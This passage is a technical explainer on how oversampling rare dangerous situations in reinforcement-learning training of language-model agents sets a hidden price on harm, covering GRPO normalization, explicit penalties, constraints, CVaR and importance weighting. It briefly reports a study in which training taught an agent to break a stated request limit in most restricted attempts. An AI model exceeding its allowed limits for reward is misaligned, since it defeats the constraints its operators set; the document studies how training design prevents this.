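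This calculation covers one decision between two actions, where every attempt in a group faces the same data. With more actions or partial scores, the size of a loss has some effect, but the division still limits that effect.

Tang and colleagues ran into this problem. After the first stage of training, nearly 80% of their groups contained no safety violation, and the attempts in those groups differed mainly in secondary matters such as comfort. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gave these small differences about as much influence as collisions. They replaced the standard deviation with one fixed constant for all groups and reported better safety on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* proposes applying the multiplier after the division instead. Either change lets a developer set the weight on harm through the reward again.

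### Problems with a price set through the mix

The extra weight that oversampling puts on harm does not appear in the reward function, so nobody reviewing the reward will find it. Elkan's paper shows why this matters. A public dataset about bank loans included a table of costs, which assigned 0 to refusing an applicant who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing one who would have repaid. Elkan pointed out that the table was inconsistent, because the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. He could find the error because the dataset listed its costs.

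A developer can also count the same harm twice. If a deletion earns 1 when it goes well and loses 100 when it goes badly, the 100 is presumably already an estimate of the damage. The training mix multiplies that estimate by 111, and nobody chose the resulting 11,200 as a measure of the harm. But with the bounded reward, the multiplication adds a penalty for harm that was missing.

The multiplier applies to every reward in the oversampled stratum, not only to the reward for the harmful act. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 for asking its question clearly and 0.7 for asking it vaguely. That difference of 0.1 counts 111 times as much when the data is live. But if an agent deletes disposable logs and emails private records to a stranger along the way, the harm occurs in the ordinary stratum, where oversampling adds no penalty.

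If the reward favors the harmful act, oversampling strengthens that incentive too. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model with GRPO on tasks where breaking a rule stated in the instructions earned more than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent could complete more jobs by exceeding its allowance of external requests. After the same amount of training on such tasks, the agent committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts when they made up 25% of the mix, and in 81.3% when they made up all of it. With continued training, the violation rate for the 25% mix reached 97.9%. The larger share seems to have made the agent learn the violations sooner, while the reward determined what it learned.

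The price also depends on the deployment rate, which the developer may never have measured. With 10% live data in training and the stated rewards, the implied price is:

| Live data in deployment | Ratio of enrichments | Gap between asking and wrongly deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,111 | about 112,000 |
| 0.1% | 111 | about 11,200 |
| 1% | 11 | about 1,110 |
| 10% | 1 | 100.8 |

The agent is identical in every row. If dangerous situations make up 1% of live data at one company and 0.01% at another, the agent's hidden price on harm is a hundred times higher at the second.

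In practice, developers often search for a mix that works. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tests supervised fine-tuning of chat models on different ratios of helpful answers to refusals. With 30% refusals in the mix, ALLaM refused 94.7% of harmful prompts and 28.1% of harmless ones. With 5% refusals, those figures fell to 92.4% and 17.7%. Another model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts at the 5% setting, so a ratio that suited one model had too few refusals for the other.

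In *DataRx* (2026), a larger share of safety data usually led to more unnecessary refusals, and in some cases it also made attacks on the model more successful. Neither study trained agents or used reinforcement learning, but they suggest that the formula for an ideal learner poorly predicts how a particular model will respond.

### Stating the penalty in the reward

A developer can instead leave the mix to do the sampling, correct for it, and state the aversion to harm directly. The simplest way is a larger penalty. Shen subtracted a fixed amount λ from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule at any point, and gave the condition for this to make obeying the rules the best policy:

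$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

V_s\* is the highest reward available by breaking a rule, and V_c\* is the highest without breaking one. Shen used λ = 1. On the task with the request allowance, the agent trained with the penalty finished the job without a violation in 91.7% of restricted attempts, compared with 25.0% for the agent trained on task reward alone and 72.9% for the original model. It had not just learned to avoid external requests, because it used the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts when the instructions permitted them. It did slightly less work than the agent trained without the penalty, scoring 0.965 against 0.999.

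A small penalty is enough when the agent can tell from the rules that an action is harmful. When the danger is ambiguous, the penalty must be larger because it applies only some of the time. Suppose deleting data earns 1, minus λ if the data is live, and asking first earns 0.8. If the data is live with probability p, asking is better only when pλ exceeds 0.2. So λ must exceed 0.2 if the agent knows the data is live, but 200 if it knows only that the data is live in 0.1% of deployment cases.

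An explicit penalty suits a developer who can detect the harmful act automatically and is willing to choose a number for how bad it is. The penalty applies only to that act, and it keeps its meaning when the training mix changes, as long as importance weights correct for the change. It is less useful with a standard GRPO trainer, because it can reverse the ranking of attempts in a group but its size otherwise matters little.

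### Limiting the rate of harm

Some developers find it easier to say how much harm they would tolerate than how heavily to penalize one harmful act. They can use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping one or more separate costs below set limits. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this framework to language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method that does this with human preferences. One model learns to score helpfulness and another learns to score harm, and training maximizes the helpfulness score while limiting the average harm score.

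The usual solution turns the limit back into a penalty. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user sets the limit, and the training algorithm adjusts a multiplier that controls the penalty for exceeding it. The algorithm typically raises the multiplier while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under.

Suppose the developer allows the agent to destroy live data in at most 0.05% of deployment tasks. If the agent has no evidence about whether the data is live, the best policy is to delete in a random half of its tasks and ask in the rest. The multiplier settles at 200, the penalty at which deleting and asking are equally good, so the developer doesn't have to choose the penalty.

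The limit has to refer to deployment frequencies. If the developer applies 0.05% to the uncorrected training mix, where 10% of tasks are dangerous, the limit allows the agent to delete live data in only 0.5% of the dangerous tasks. A limit on an average also permits uneven harm. An agent could satisfy it by always destroying one kind of live data and never another, as long as the first kind is rare enough.

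*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes adjustable multipliers because they do not guarantee that the final model is both safe and optimal. Its own method applies a fixed penalty only when the expected cost exceeds the limit, so it also controls the average cost rather than the cost of each response. Later versions of Safe RLHF replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

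### Optimizing the worst outcomes

A third group of methods changes the average that training maximizes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average reward over the worst α share of outcomes. The cutoff for that share is the *value at risk*, the lowest reward z such that at least a fraction α of outcomes are at or below z. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to maximize CVaR using a threshold η, which corresponds to this formula:

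$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

If α is 1% and an agent always deletes, the worst 1% of its deployment tasks includes all the live cases, which make up a tenth of that 1%. Its CVaR is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1, the same as its average reward on the 10% mix. Always asking has a CVaR of 0.8, so the agent learns to ask. For the always-delete policy, oversampling live data a hundredfold is equivalent to optimizing the average of the worst 1% of outcomes.

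The average on the mix and the CVaR differ for policies that use evidence. An agent that deletes only data nobody has read in 90 days averages 0.54 on the mix, but its CVaR is 0.40. Destroyed live data has the same weight in both figures, but successful deletions raise only the average, because they fall outside the tail that defines CVaR. This makes CVaR the more cautious measure.

CVaR is useful to a developer who cannot list the dangerous situations in advance, because it identifies them by the agent's low scores. This requires a reward that ranks bad outcomes correctly. If destroying live data and failing at a harmless task both earn 0, and 5% of tasks fail harmlessly, most of the worst 1% of outcomes will be harmless failures.

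CVaR training still needs a way to find rare events. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the tail cutoff from each batch of episodes. At α = 1%, only about five episodes in a batch of 500 fall in the tail, and at deployment rates most batches of that size contain no live data. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) contrasts CVaR training with its own method, which samples low-reward outputs more often so that rare failures produce more updates. Like exploration, that method changes what the model does but not the situations it faces.

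### What recent training reports disclose

Shen's report is unusually explicit among recent reports on training agents, giving the penalty, its size and the condition it must meet. *RUBAS* (2026) includes safety in the reward through separate scores for tool use, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge that compares whole attempts at the same task and awards between 0 and 3 points for safety and appropriateness. The judge can score an early refusal above a late one, but the scale is too narrow to show that one harm is a hundred times worse than another. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains on safety and capability examples together before a final stage of reinforcement learning for capability.

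The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest statement of a mix, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones in safety reinforcement learning. Most of the tasks are single requests, but some are longer conversations or involve tools. If 1% of real requests were harmful, this mix would multiply the rewards in harmful tasks by 495 relative to harmless ones. If 0.1% were harmful, the factor would be 4,995. The factor should not change the best response to an openly harmful request, because the agent can see the danger. It could matter more for the gray-area prompts also used in training, where the user's purpose may be unclear.

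OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on conflicting edits but did not publish the size of the reward or how often such conflicts occur in training and in deployment, so nobody outside the company can work out how much weight the training gave to not overwriting a user's work.

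## Importance weights and the variance they add

A developer can oversample dangerous situations without changing how much they count by scaling each episode's effect on learning by an *importance weight*. The weight is the probability of the episode's situation in deployment divided by its probability in training. In the deletion example, episodes with live data get a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and episodes with disposable data get 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. With these weights, training follows the deployment average again. But uneven weights add variance, so a batch holds less information than its size suggests, and in long episodes most of the information can be lost.

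According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the technique goes back to Kahn, who in 1949 used a biased sampling distribution to study how neutrons travel through matter.

### Why the weighted average is correct

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in deployment, q(x) its probability in the training mix, and f(x) any quantity the trainer measures in that situation. The weighted average over the training mix is

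$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

$$=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]$$

The q's cancel and leave the deployment average, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average equals the true value. The proof assumes shared support: every situation that can occur in deployment must have some chance of being drawn in training, because weights can't correct for situations that are never drawn.

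With the weights, a policy that always deletes gets 1.11 for a safe deletion and −100 × 0.01 = −1 for destroying a data set. Its average over the training mix is 0.9 × 1.11 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.899, the same as in deployment. The average was −9.1 without the weights.

In a policy gradient, f is the whole update from one episode:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,G_t\right]$$

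Only the trainer needs to know x to look up the weight, so the correction still works when the agent is unsure whether a situation is dangerous. Without the correction, the training mix would change the agent's decisions in those cases.

### Weights on situations and weights on actions

Papers on language models usually mean something else by "importance weight". The full correction for an episode has a factor for everything that training changed:

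$$\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(\text{episode})}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{episode})}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\;\prod_t\frac{p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{q(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}$$

The π ratios weight actions, and they matter because trainers reuse episodes that a slightly older version of the model, π_old, produced. The p/q ratios weight the environment and correct for oversampling. Any factor the developer leaves unchanged cancels. If the developer changes only the share of tasks with live data, p(x)/q(x) is the only environment weight left, and the developer doesn't need to know the probability of each tool output.

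Action weights are known for adding variance. A language model's response is a long series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that multiplying the ratios over a whole response gives severe variance, so trainers usually apply each token's ratio separately. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) compares capping the ratio with setting it to 1. A cap reduces the variance from large ratios, while setting the ratio to 1 removes that variance entirely but generally biases the gradient. In the experiments in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), removing the weights consistently gave more stable training and better final performance than full correction.

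These results don't justify dropping environment weights. When a trainer reuses recent episodes, π_θ and π_old are close, so most action ratios are near 1 and ignoring them introduces little bias. But the environment weight for live data stays at 0.01 throughout training, so ignoring it trains the agent for a world where 10% of the data is live.

Importance weights on the actions don't correct for oversampled situations. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual estimate, which averages over several responses to one prompt, is unbiased only for that prompt. It is unbiased for the whole objective if the prompts come from the target distribution. Oversampling breaks that condition, so the estimate needs an environment weight to be unbiased for the whole objective.

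### Effective sample size

Suppose the trainer is estimating something unrelated to danger, such as how the agent should format a file name. Let f average zero and have the same variance σ² in every situation. The variance of one weighted sample is then

$$\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2\sigma^2=\sigma^2\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}$$

The sum on the right is the *second moment* of the weights, and it is never below 1. An unweighted sample from deployment has variance σ², so n weighted samples are only as informative as

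$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_x p(x)^2/q(x)}$$

unweighted ones. This number is the *effective sample size*. For the 10% mix, the second moment is 0.999²/0.9 + 0.001²/0.1 = 1.109, so the effective sample size is about 90% of the batch.

The last column of the following table gives the per-episode variance of the estimated margin of deleting over asking when the agent always deletes. This margin does depend on danger. To estimate it, the trainer subtracts the 0.8 for asking from each reward and then applies the weight.

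| Live data in training | Weight, live | Weight, disposable | Effective sample size | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10.19 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 90% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 9.99 | 10% | 0.40 |

The effective sample size shrinks because disposable tasks, which make up nearly all of deployment, become scarcer in the batch, so each has to count for more. The tiny weights on live-data tasks don't cause this loss. With a danger this rare, the effective sample size is roughly the batch size times the share of disposable tasks in the batch.

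Effective sample size ignores the rewards, so it does not measure the benefit the developer wanted. The margin has about 75 times less variance on the 10% mix than at natural rates. Estimating it to within a third of its true size took about 9,400 episodes at natural rates, and it takes about 125 with weights. In a weighted batch of 500, the expected number of episodes with live data is 50, and deletion looks worse than asking only if there are more than 90, whereas at natural rates a single live case was enough to erase the margin.

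Even when dangerous situations make up 90% of the batch, the margin is about 25 times less noisy than at natural rates, but the agent learns about ordinary work from only the remaining tenth. A developer choosing the share has to weigh learning from dangerous situations against learning from ordinary work.

### Precision without extra caution

A weighted batch of 500 episodes contains about 50 live cases, each with a weight of 0.01. Their total weight is about 0.5, which matches the average number of live cases in a batch sampled at the deployment rate, so the expected update is the same. At the deployment rate, 61% of batches contain no live case and the rest contain at least one at full weight, whereas the total weight of live cases in a weighted batch is always close to 0.5.

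Weights make learning more precise, but they don't make the agent more careful than it would become with unlimited training at natural rates. The weighted agent in the example learns to delete when it has no evidence, and it destroys live data in about one in a thousand such tasks. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to change the reward.

Weights also undo much of the speedup that oversampling gives when the danger is visible. In the earlier count of 10,000 groups of attempts, the 10% mix produced about 340 groups from which the agent could learn to ask about visibly live data, compared with about 3 at natural rates. With weights of 0.01, those 340 groups change the model about as much in total as 3.4 unweighted groups would, though more steadily.

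To keep the speed gained from oversampling, a developer could leave a stratum unweighted if the danger in it is always visible, since the proportion of dangerous situations doesn't change the best response there. This is safe only if the agent can read the evidence and the habit of asking doesn't spread to other tasks.

### Why the weights break down in long episodes

The numbers so far are for episodes with one random draw. An agent may instead face a new chance of danger at every step, for instance when each tool call might touch a file that somebody else is editing. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, and the developer raises the chance of a hazard at each step from 0.1% to 5%. The episode's weight is then the product of 50 ratios, with 0.999/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for each step without a hazard and 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 for each step with one.

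The second moment of the weights also multiplies across steps. For one step it is 0.999²/0.95 + 0.001²/0.05 = 1.0505, and over 50 steps it grows to 1.0505^50, or about 11.8. This reduces the effective sample size to about 8% of the actual one, because 92% of the training episodes now contain at least one hazard, while 95% of deployment episodes contain none. The training episodes without a hazard make up only 7.7% of the batch, or about 38 episodes out of 500, but each gets a weight of 12.4, so together they carry 95% of the total weight.

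With 200 steps at the same rates, the effective sample size falls to about one for every 19,000 episodes. The developer would do better to raise the rate less, or to decide once per episode whether it will contain a hazard. If half the training episodes are hazard-free and the other half follow the natural distribution of episodes with at least one hazard, the weights are about 1.9 for the hazard-free episodes and 0.1 for the others, and the effective sample size is 55% of the number of episodes.

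### Algorithms that learn the sampling rate

Frank and colleagues avoided choosing the rate by hand. In their setting, a rare event happens at each step with a known probability ε, whatever the agent does, and the simulator can raise that probability to ε̂. Each step with a rare event gets the weight ε/ε̂, and every other step gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). The algorithm keeps two running totals, T for how much rare events contribute to the estimated value and U for how much ordinary steps contribute, and it sets

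$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

The algorithm starts with ε̂ = 1/2 and keeps it between δ and 1 − δ, so that both kinds of step keep occurring and no weight exceeds 1/δ. For the policy that always deletes, T is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and U is 0.999, so the rule gives live data a share of 9.1%. At that share every weighted reward has the same size, about 1.1, so no single episode dominates the average.

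Their small test used randomly generated chains of ten ordinary states and one rare-event state, which the simulation entered with probability 0.001. The average reward was 10,000 for entering the rare-event state and about 1 elsewhere. Over 70 runs, the algorithm had lower error than the ordinary method, even though the ordinary method received 2,300 times as much data. It also did almost as well as an older algorithm that could change every transition probability in the chain, although it controlled only the rate of the rare event.

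In the telecommunications test, raising the daily failure rate from about 0.9% to 15.5% made each link fail about every 54 days instead of every four years. The weights were about 0.06 for days with a failure and 1.17 for other days. Episodes lasted ten simulated years, so the product of the weights over a whole episode would have been useless. The algorithm instead updates its value estimates after every step, using that step's weight. Frank and colleagues could also drop the running product of weights that their method would otherwise have needed, because ordinary and failure states had separate features.

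Their figure of 0.9% looks wrong, because nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days produce at least one failure on about 0.6% of days. If each simulated link did fail once in 1,460 days, the weights overstated failures by nearly half. A weight's accuracy depends on the deployment rate in its numerator, which may be hard to measure for an agent.

Frank and colleagues estimated the value of a fixed policy, a simple rule for building the network and adding capacity. *FIRE* uses the same weights while the policy is still changing. Its proof uses the cancellation shown above, in which the altered probability of each transition times its weight equals the true probability. The best policy for the weighted simulator is therefore also the best policy for the real system.

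Ciosek and Whiteson's method, OFFER, alternates between improving the policy with a weighted policy gradient and adjusting the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of that gradient. They tested it on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted to the right, which changed when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. They averaged the results over 48 runs.

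OFFER came to sample the rare event in about 80% of episodes when the agent could see whether it was happening, and in about 90% when it was hidden. By the formula above, these rates leave effective sample sizes of about 20% and 10%, yet OFFER did far better than an ordinary policy gradient in both versions. In the visible version, the ordinary method improved only on normal episodes, which contributed almost nothing to the total penalty. OFFER learned the normal episodes more slowly, as its small effective sample size would predict. In the hidden version, OFFER soon caught up on normal episodes because they were similar to the rare ones and the agent used the same features for both.

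The rates of 80% and 90% reflect the size of the penalties. If the penalty for a shifted episode is 1,000 times that for a normal one, and 1% of episodes are shifted, those episodes account for 10 out of 10.99, or 91%, of the expected penalty. Frank and colleagues' rule would therefore also choose a rate of about 90%. A software agent with milder penalties would need much less oversampling.

Ciosek and Whiteson proved that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy under any sampling distribution that gives every possibility some probability, and that a bad choice of distribution only slows convergence. But the importance weight in their gradient is a product over all the steps of an episode, so a bad choice could slow training enormously when hazards can arise at each step.

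### Reducing the variance, and what it costs

Some remedies leave the estimate unbiased. One is to subtract a reference level, called a *baseline*, from the reward. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. With importance weights, the order of operations affects the variance. If the trainer weights the rewards for deletion on the 10% mix and then subtracts 0.8, the variance per episode is 0.40. Subtracting 0.8 first and then weighting the difference reduces it to 0.14. Frank and colleagues' update, which *FIRE* adopts, multiplies the new estimate by the weight but subtracts the old one unweighted, so it has some of this avoidable noise.

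The baseline may also use information that the agent lacks. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) gave the hidden environment variable to the baseline but not to the policy. In the deletion example, if the agent deletes half the time, replacing a common baseline of 0.8 with the average reward for each kind of data roughly halves the variance of the weighted gradient. Methods that subtract the average reward of several attempts at the same task get this benefit automatically, because all the attempts use the same data.

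*Per-decision weights* shorten the products of ratios in long episodes. A reward at step 10 can't depend on hazards at steps 11 to 50, and the later ratios average 1, so the trainer can leave them out. The multi-step version of *FIRE* does this. In the 50-step example, a reward at step 10 keeps 61% of the sample, and one at step 50 keeps 8%. Per-decision weights make no difference in the many agent tasks that give a single score at the end.

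Another unbiased remedy, called *defensive* importance sampling, is to draw some of the training data from the deployment distribution. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which searches simulations for rare safety failures, warns that this limits the ratio for a single state but not the product of ratios over many states. Mixing whole episodes does limit the product. Suppose half of the 50-step episodes run at the natural hazard rate and the other half at 5%, and the trainer computes each weight from the combined distribution. No weight can exceed 2, because every episode is at least half as likely in training as in deployment. The second moment of the weights equals their average at deployment frequencies, so it can't exceed 2 either, and the effective sample size is at least half the number of episodes.

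Other remedies accept some bias. *Self-normalizing* divides the weighted sum by the batch's total weight instead of its number of episodes. It goes back at least to Kong's 1992 report on standardized weights, which *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) cites. If a batch contains too many disposable tasks, their extra weight also raises the divisor, so much of the error cancels. For the reward from deleting on the 10% mix, this reduces the variance from 0.40 to about 0.11. The bias in a batch of 500 is about −0.0002, negligible next to a margin of 0.099.

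The bias grows quickly as batches get smaller. With a single episode, the normalized weight is always 1, so there is no correction. Suppose half the training tasks have live data and the trainer normalizes within mini-batches of eight episodes. One mini-batch in 256 contains only live data, which gets full weight. On average, the agent learns as if about 0.5% of the data were live. That is above the 0.198% at which asking becomes the better choice, so the agent would ask when it should delete. A trainer can avoid this by dividing by a fixed constant instead of the batch average, since the true average of the weights is 1 for any mix.

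*Clipping* caps the weights. The largest weights belong to ordinary situations, so a cap makes danger look more common than it is. On the 10% mix, a cap of 2 has no effect, because no weight exceeds 1.11. On the 90% mix, the same cap cuts the weight for disposable data from 9.99 to 2, and the agent learns as if 0.5% of the data were live. Any cap below about 5 changes the agent's decision to asking. In the 50-step example, capping the weight of 12.4 at 5 raises the weighted share of episodes with hazards from 4.9% to 11%.

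A smoother version raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full correction and 0 is none. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* uses such an exponent to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest weights so that its search can make progress. On the 10% mix, α = 0.5 trains the agent as if about 1% of the data were live. The agent deletes without evidence only when α is above about 0.85, so a smaller correction leaves its decision the same as no correction would.

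### Methods that avoid the weights

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson object that OFFER needs a full model of how the environment changes from step to step, and that its weights can become unstable if the hidden variable affects anything after the initial state. They also question its goal of minimizing gradient variance, since the sampling distribution that does this may not be the one that helps the policy improve most. In their version of Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot had a target speed of 2 in 98% of episodes and a target of 4, with a large bonus, in the other 2%. Training with OFFER produced a policy that ignored the bonus, as did training at natural rates.

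Fingerprint policy optimisation leaves the weights out of the policy update and accepts a biased gradient. After each update, it runs the new policy under the possible values of the environment variable and averages the results according to how probable each value is in deployment. A statistical model uses these averages to predict which sampling distribution will produce the best next policy. Because the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, the method represents it in the statistical model by a "fingerprint", a short summary of the states it visits or the actions it takes.

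One baseline in the same paper ran every possible value of the environment variable and weighted each value's gradient by its deployment probability. This removes the noise from sampling rare events without changing their expected influence. The baseline beat training at natural rates on both simulated robots it was tested on, but it did worse than the fingerprint method. Less noisy gradients seem to have been only part of what the agents needed, and giving the rare event more influence early in training probably helped as well.

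The bias does no harm when the same policy is better at both the true and the oversampled rates, as it was for the second robot, Ant. Running faster than a speed of 2 carried a 5% chance of damage, and the fingerprint method sampled damage at about 50%. Training without weights at a fixed damage rate between 30% and 70% was slower at first but eventually matched the fingerprint method. Staying below the speed limit was already the better policy at the true rate of 5%, and higher rates only increased its advantage. In the deletion example, the better choice changes between the two rates, so training without weights would produce an agent that asks too often.

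*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2018) avoids weights by fitting a statistical model that predicts the reward for any combination of policy and environment variable. The method, ALOQ, then averages the predictions over the known deployment distribution. The developer can therefore sample conditions as unevenly as they like, because the samples are only used to fit the model. At each step, ALOQ picks a promising policy and then the condition that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average reward.

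In one test, a simulated robot arm could break if it applied too much torque, and the exact friction in its joints was unknown. ALOQ's policy incurred a serious penalty in 0.2% of trials, against 4.2% for a policy that used only the most likely friction value and 5.5% for a version of ALOQ that chose conditions at random. But ALOQ doesn't scale to large policies. It did poorly on a simple task with a 47-parameter policy and couldn't handle the Half Cheetah policy, which has more than 20,000 parameters. Language models have billions, so ALOQ isn't an option for language-model agents.

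### Situation weights in language-model training

Published work on language models has begun to use such weights, though mostly for efficiency. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) samples prompt-response pairs unevenly in GRPO training and corrects for this with importance weights. To keep training stable, it also rescales the weights to center on 1, noting that this only multiplies the objective by a constant. That holds if the scaling factor is the same for every batch. Recomputing the factor in each small batch would be self-normalizing and would introduce the bias described above.

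*Informed Masking* (2026) tests whether the correction reduces performance. It trains diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words, and uses an uneven sampler to choose which words to mask. A second version keeps the sampler but multiplies each masked word's contribution by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability. The paper concludes that the gains come from sampling better subproblems, which both versions do, and not from the changed objective. This supports the idea that weights can preserve the benefit of uneven sampling, but the sampler chooses among words within a response, so the result may not carry over to hazards whose weights differ a hundredfold.

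*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) uses extra sampling to change the objective on purpose. It treats extra attempts and larger gradient weights as two ways to make hard prompts count for more. Importance weighting instead gives oversampled prompts smaller gradient weights, which cancels the effect of the extra attempts.

Common algorithms also weight prompts in ways their users may not have chosen. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that GRPO and two related methods give most weight to prompts on which the model succeeds about half the time and little to easy or very hard ones. *CPGD* (2025) expresses GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a weight on each prompt, equal to 1 divided by that standard deviation. An importance weight multiplies this existing weight.

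Combining the weights with GRPO goes badly in the deletion example, because GRPO's division makes a destroyed data set count no more than an unnecessary question. Multiplying by 0.01 and 1.11 corrects the frequencies but doesn't restore the difference in stakes, so the agent learns to ask only when the data is more likely than not to be live at deployment rates. It would delete a folder whose files changed last week, whereas an agent trained on the same mix without weights would ask first.

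To get the intended threshold of 1 in 505, the trainer has to multiply each group by its standard deviation as well as its importance weight. If half the attempts delete and half ask, the standard deviation is 50.4 when the data is live and 0.1 when it is disposable. The products are 0.01 × 50.4 = 0.504 and 1.11 × 0.1 = 0.111, so a group with live data should count about 4.5 times as much as one with disposable data, even though its importance weight is 111 times smaller.

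## Whether importance weights still work in large neural networks

Importance weights may have no lasting effect on a network that is large enough to fit all its training data. In experiments with image and text classifiers, the weights shaped the model's predictions early in training, but the effect later faded. The differences between agent training and those experiments should mostly make the weights more effective, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. The correction is most likely to fail when an agent meets the same few dangerous environments so often that it can memorize them.

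The proof that importance weights recover the deployment average applies to the objective, the quantity that training maximizes. It doesn't show that the weights change the trained model. A straight line fitted to curved data has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A model that fits every training example doesn't face this trade-off.

### Experiments on classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They multiplied the loss (the number that training minimizes) for one class by a factor as small as 1/256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labeled "dog" changed with the weights. By the end, most weightings gave about the same share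 as no weighting.

The 17 differently weighted models also agreed about individual images, with 82% giving the same label to a typical test image. When only the random starting point differed, 78% of models did. The 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine runs per weighting, which removes some random variation, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, changing the weights seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point.

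Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the effect of the importance weights faded slowly. With the more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the importance weights would still have affected its predictions at the end of normal training.

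L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved part of the effect of importance weights. So did batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch, although Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result awkward because the influence of an importance weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody has a principled way to set one from the other.

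*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights up to 128:1 and three random starts. The predictions converged after about 230 epochs, and again L2 regularization preserved some of the weights' effect while dropout did not. When Vo removed many images of one animal and weighted the loss to compensate, the weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2. A further test changed the proportions of subtypes within each class, but every method scored about 50% on a choice between two classes, which is no better than guessing, so the test reveals little about weights.

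### Why the effect fades

A classifier's *margin* m on an example is how strongly it favors the right label over the wrong one. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example with a large margin contributes about e^(−m). Multiplying that by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so the weight acts as a fixed shift in the margin. The weights of 0.01 and 1.11 in the deletion example differ by a shift of ln 111, about 4.7. A network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its margins. The shift of 4.7 matters when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500.

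For linear classifiers, training moves toward the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. That boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that importance weights don't affect this boundary because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the extra copies don't move the widest gap.

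Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved how fast this happens. For a linear classifier on data it can separate perfectly, the distance between the current direction of the boundary and its final direction is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

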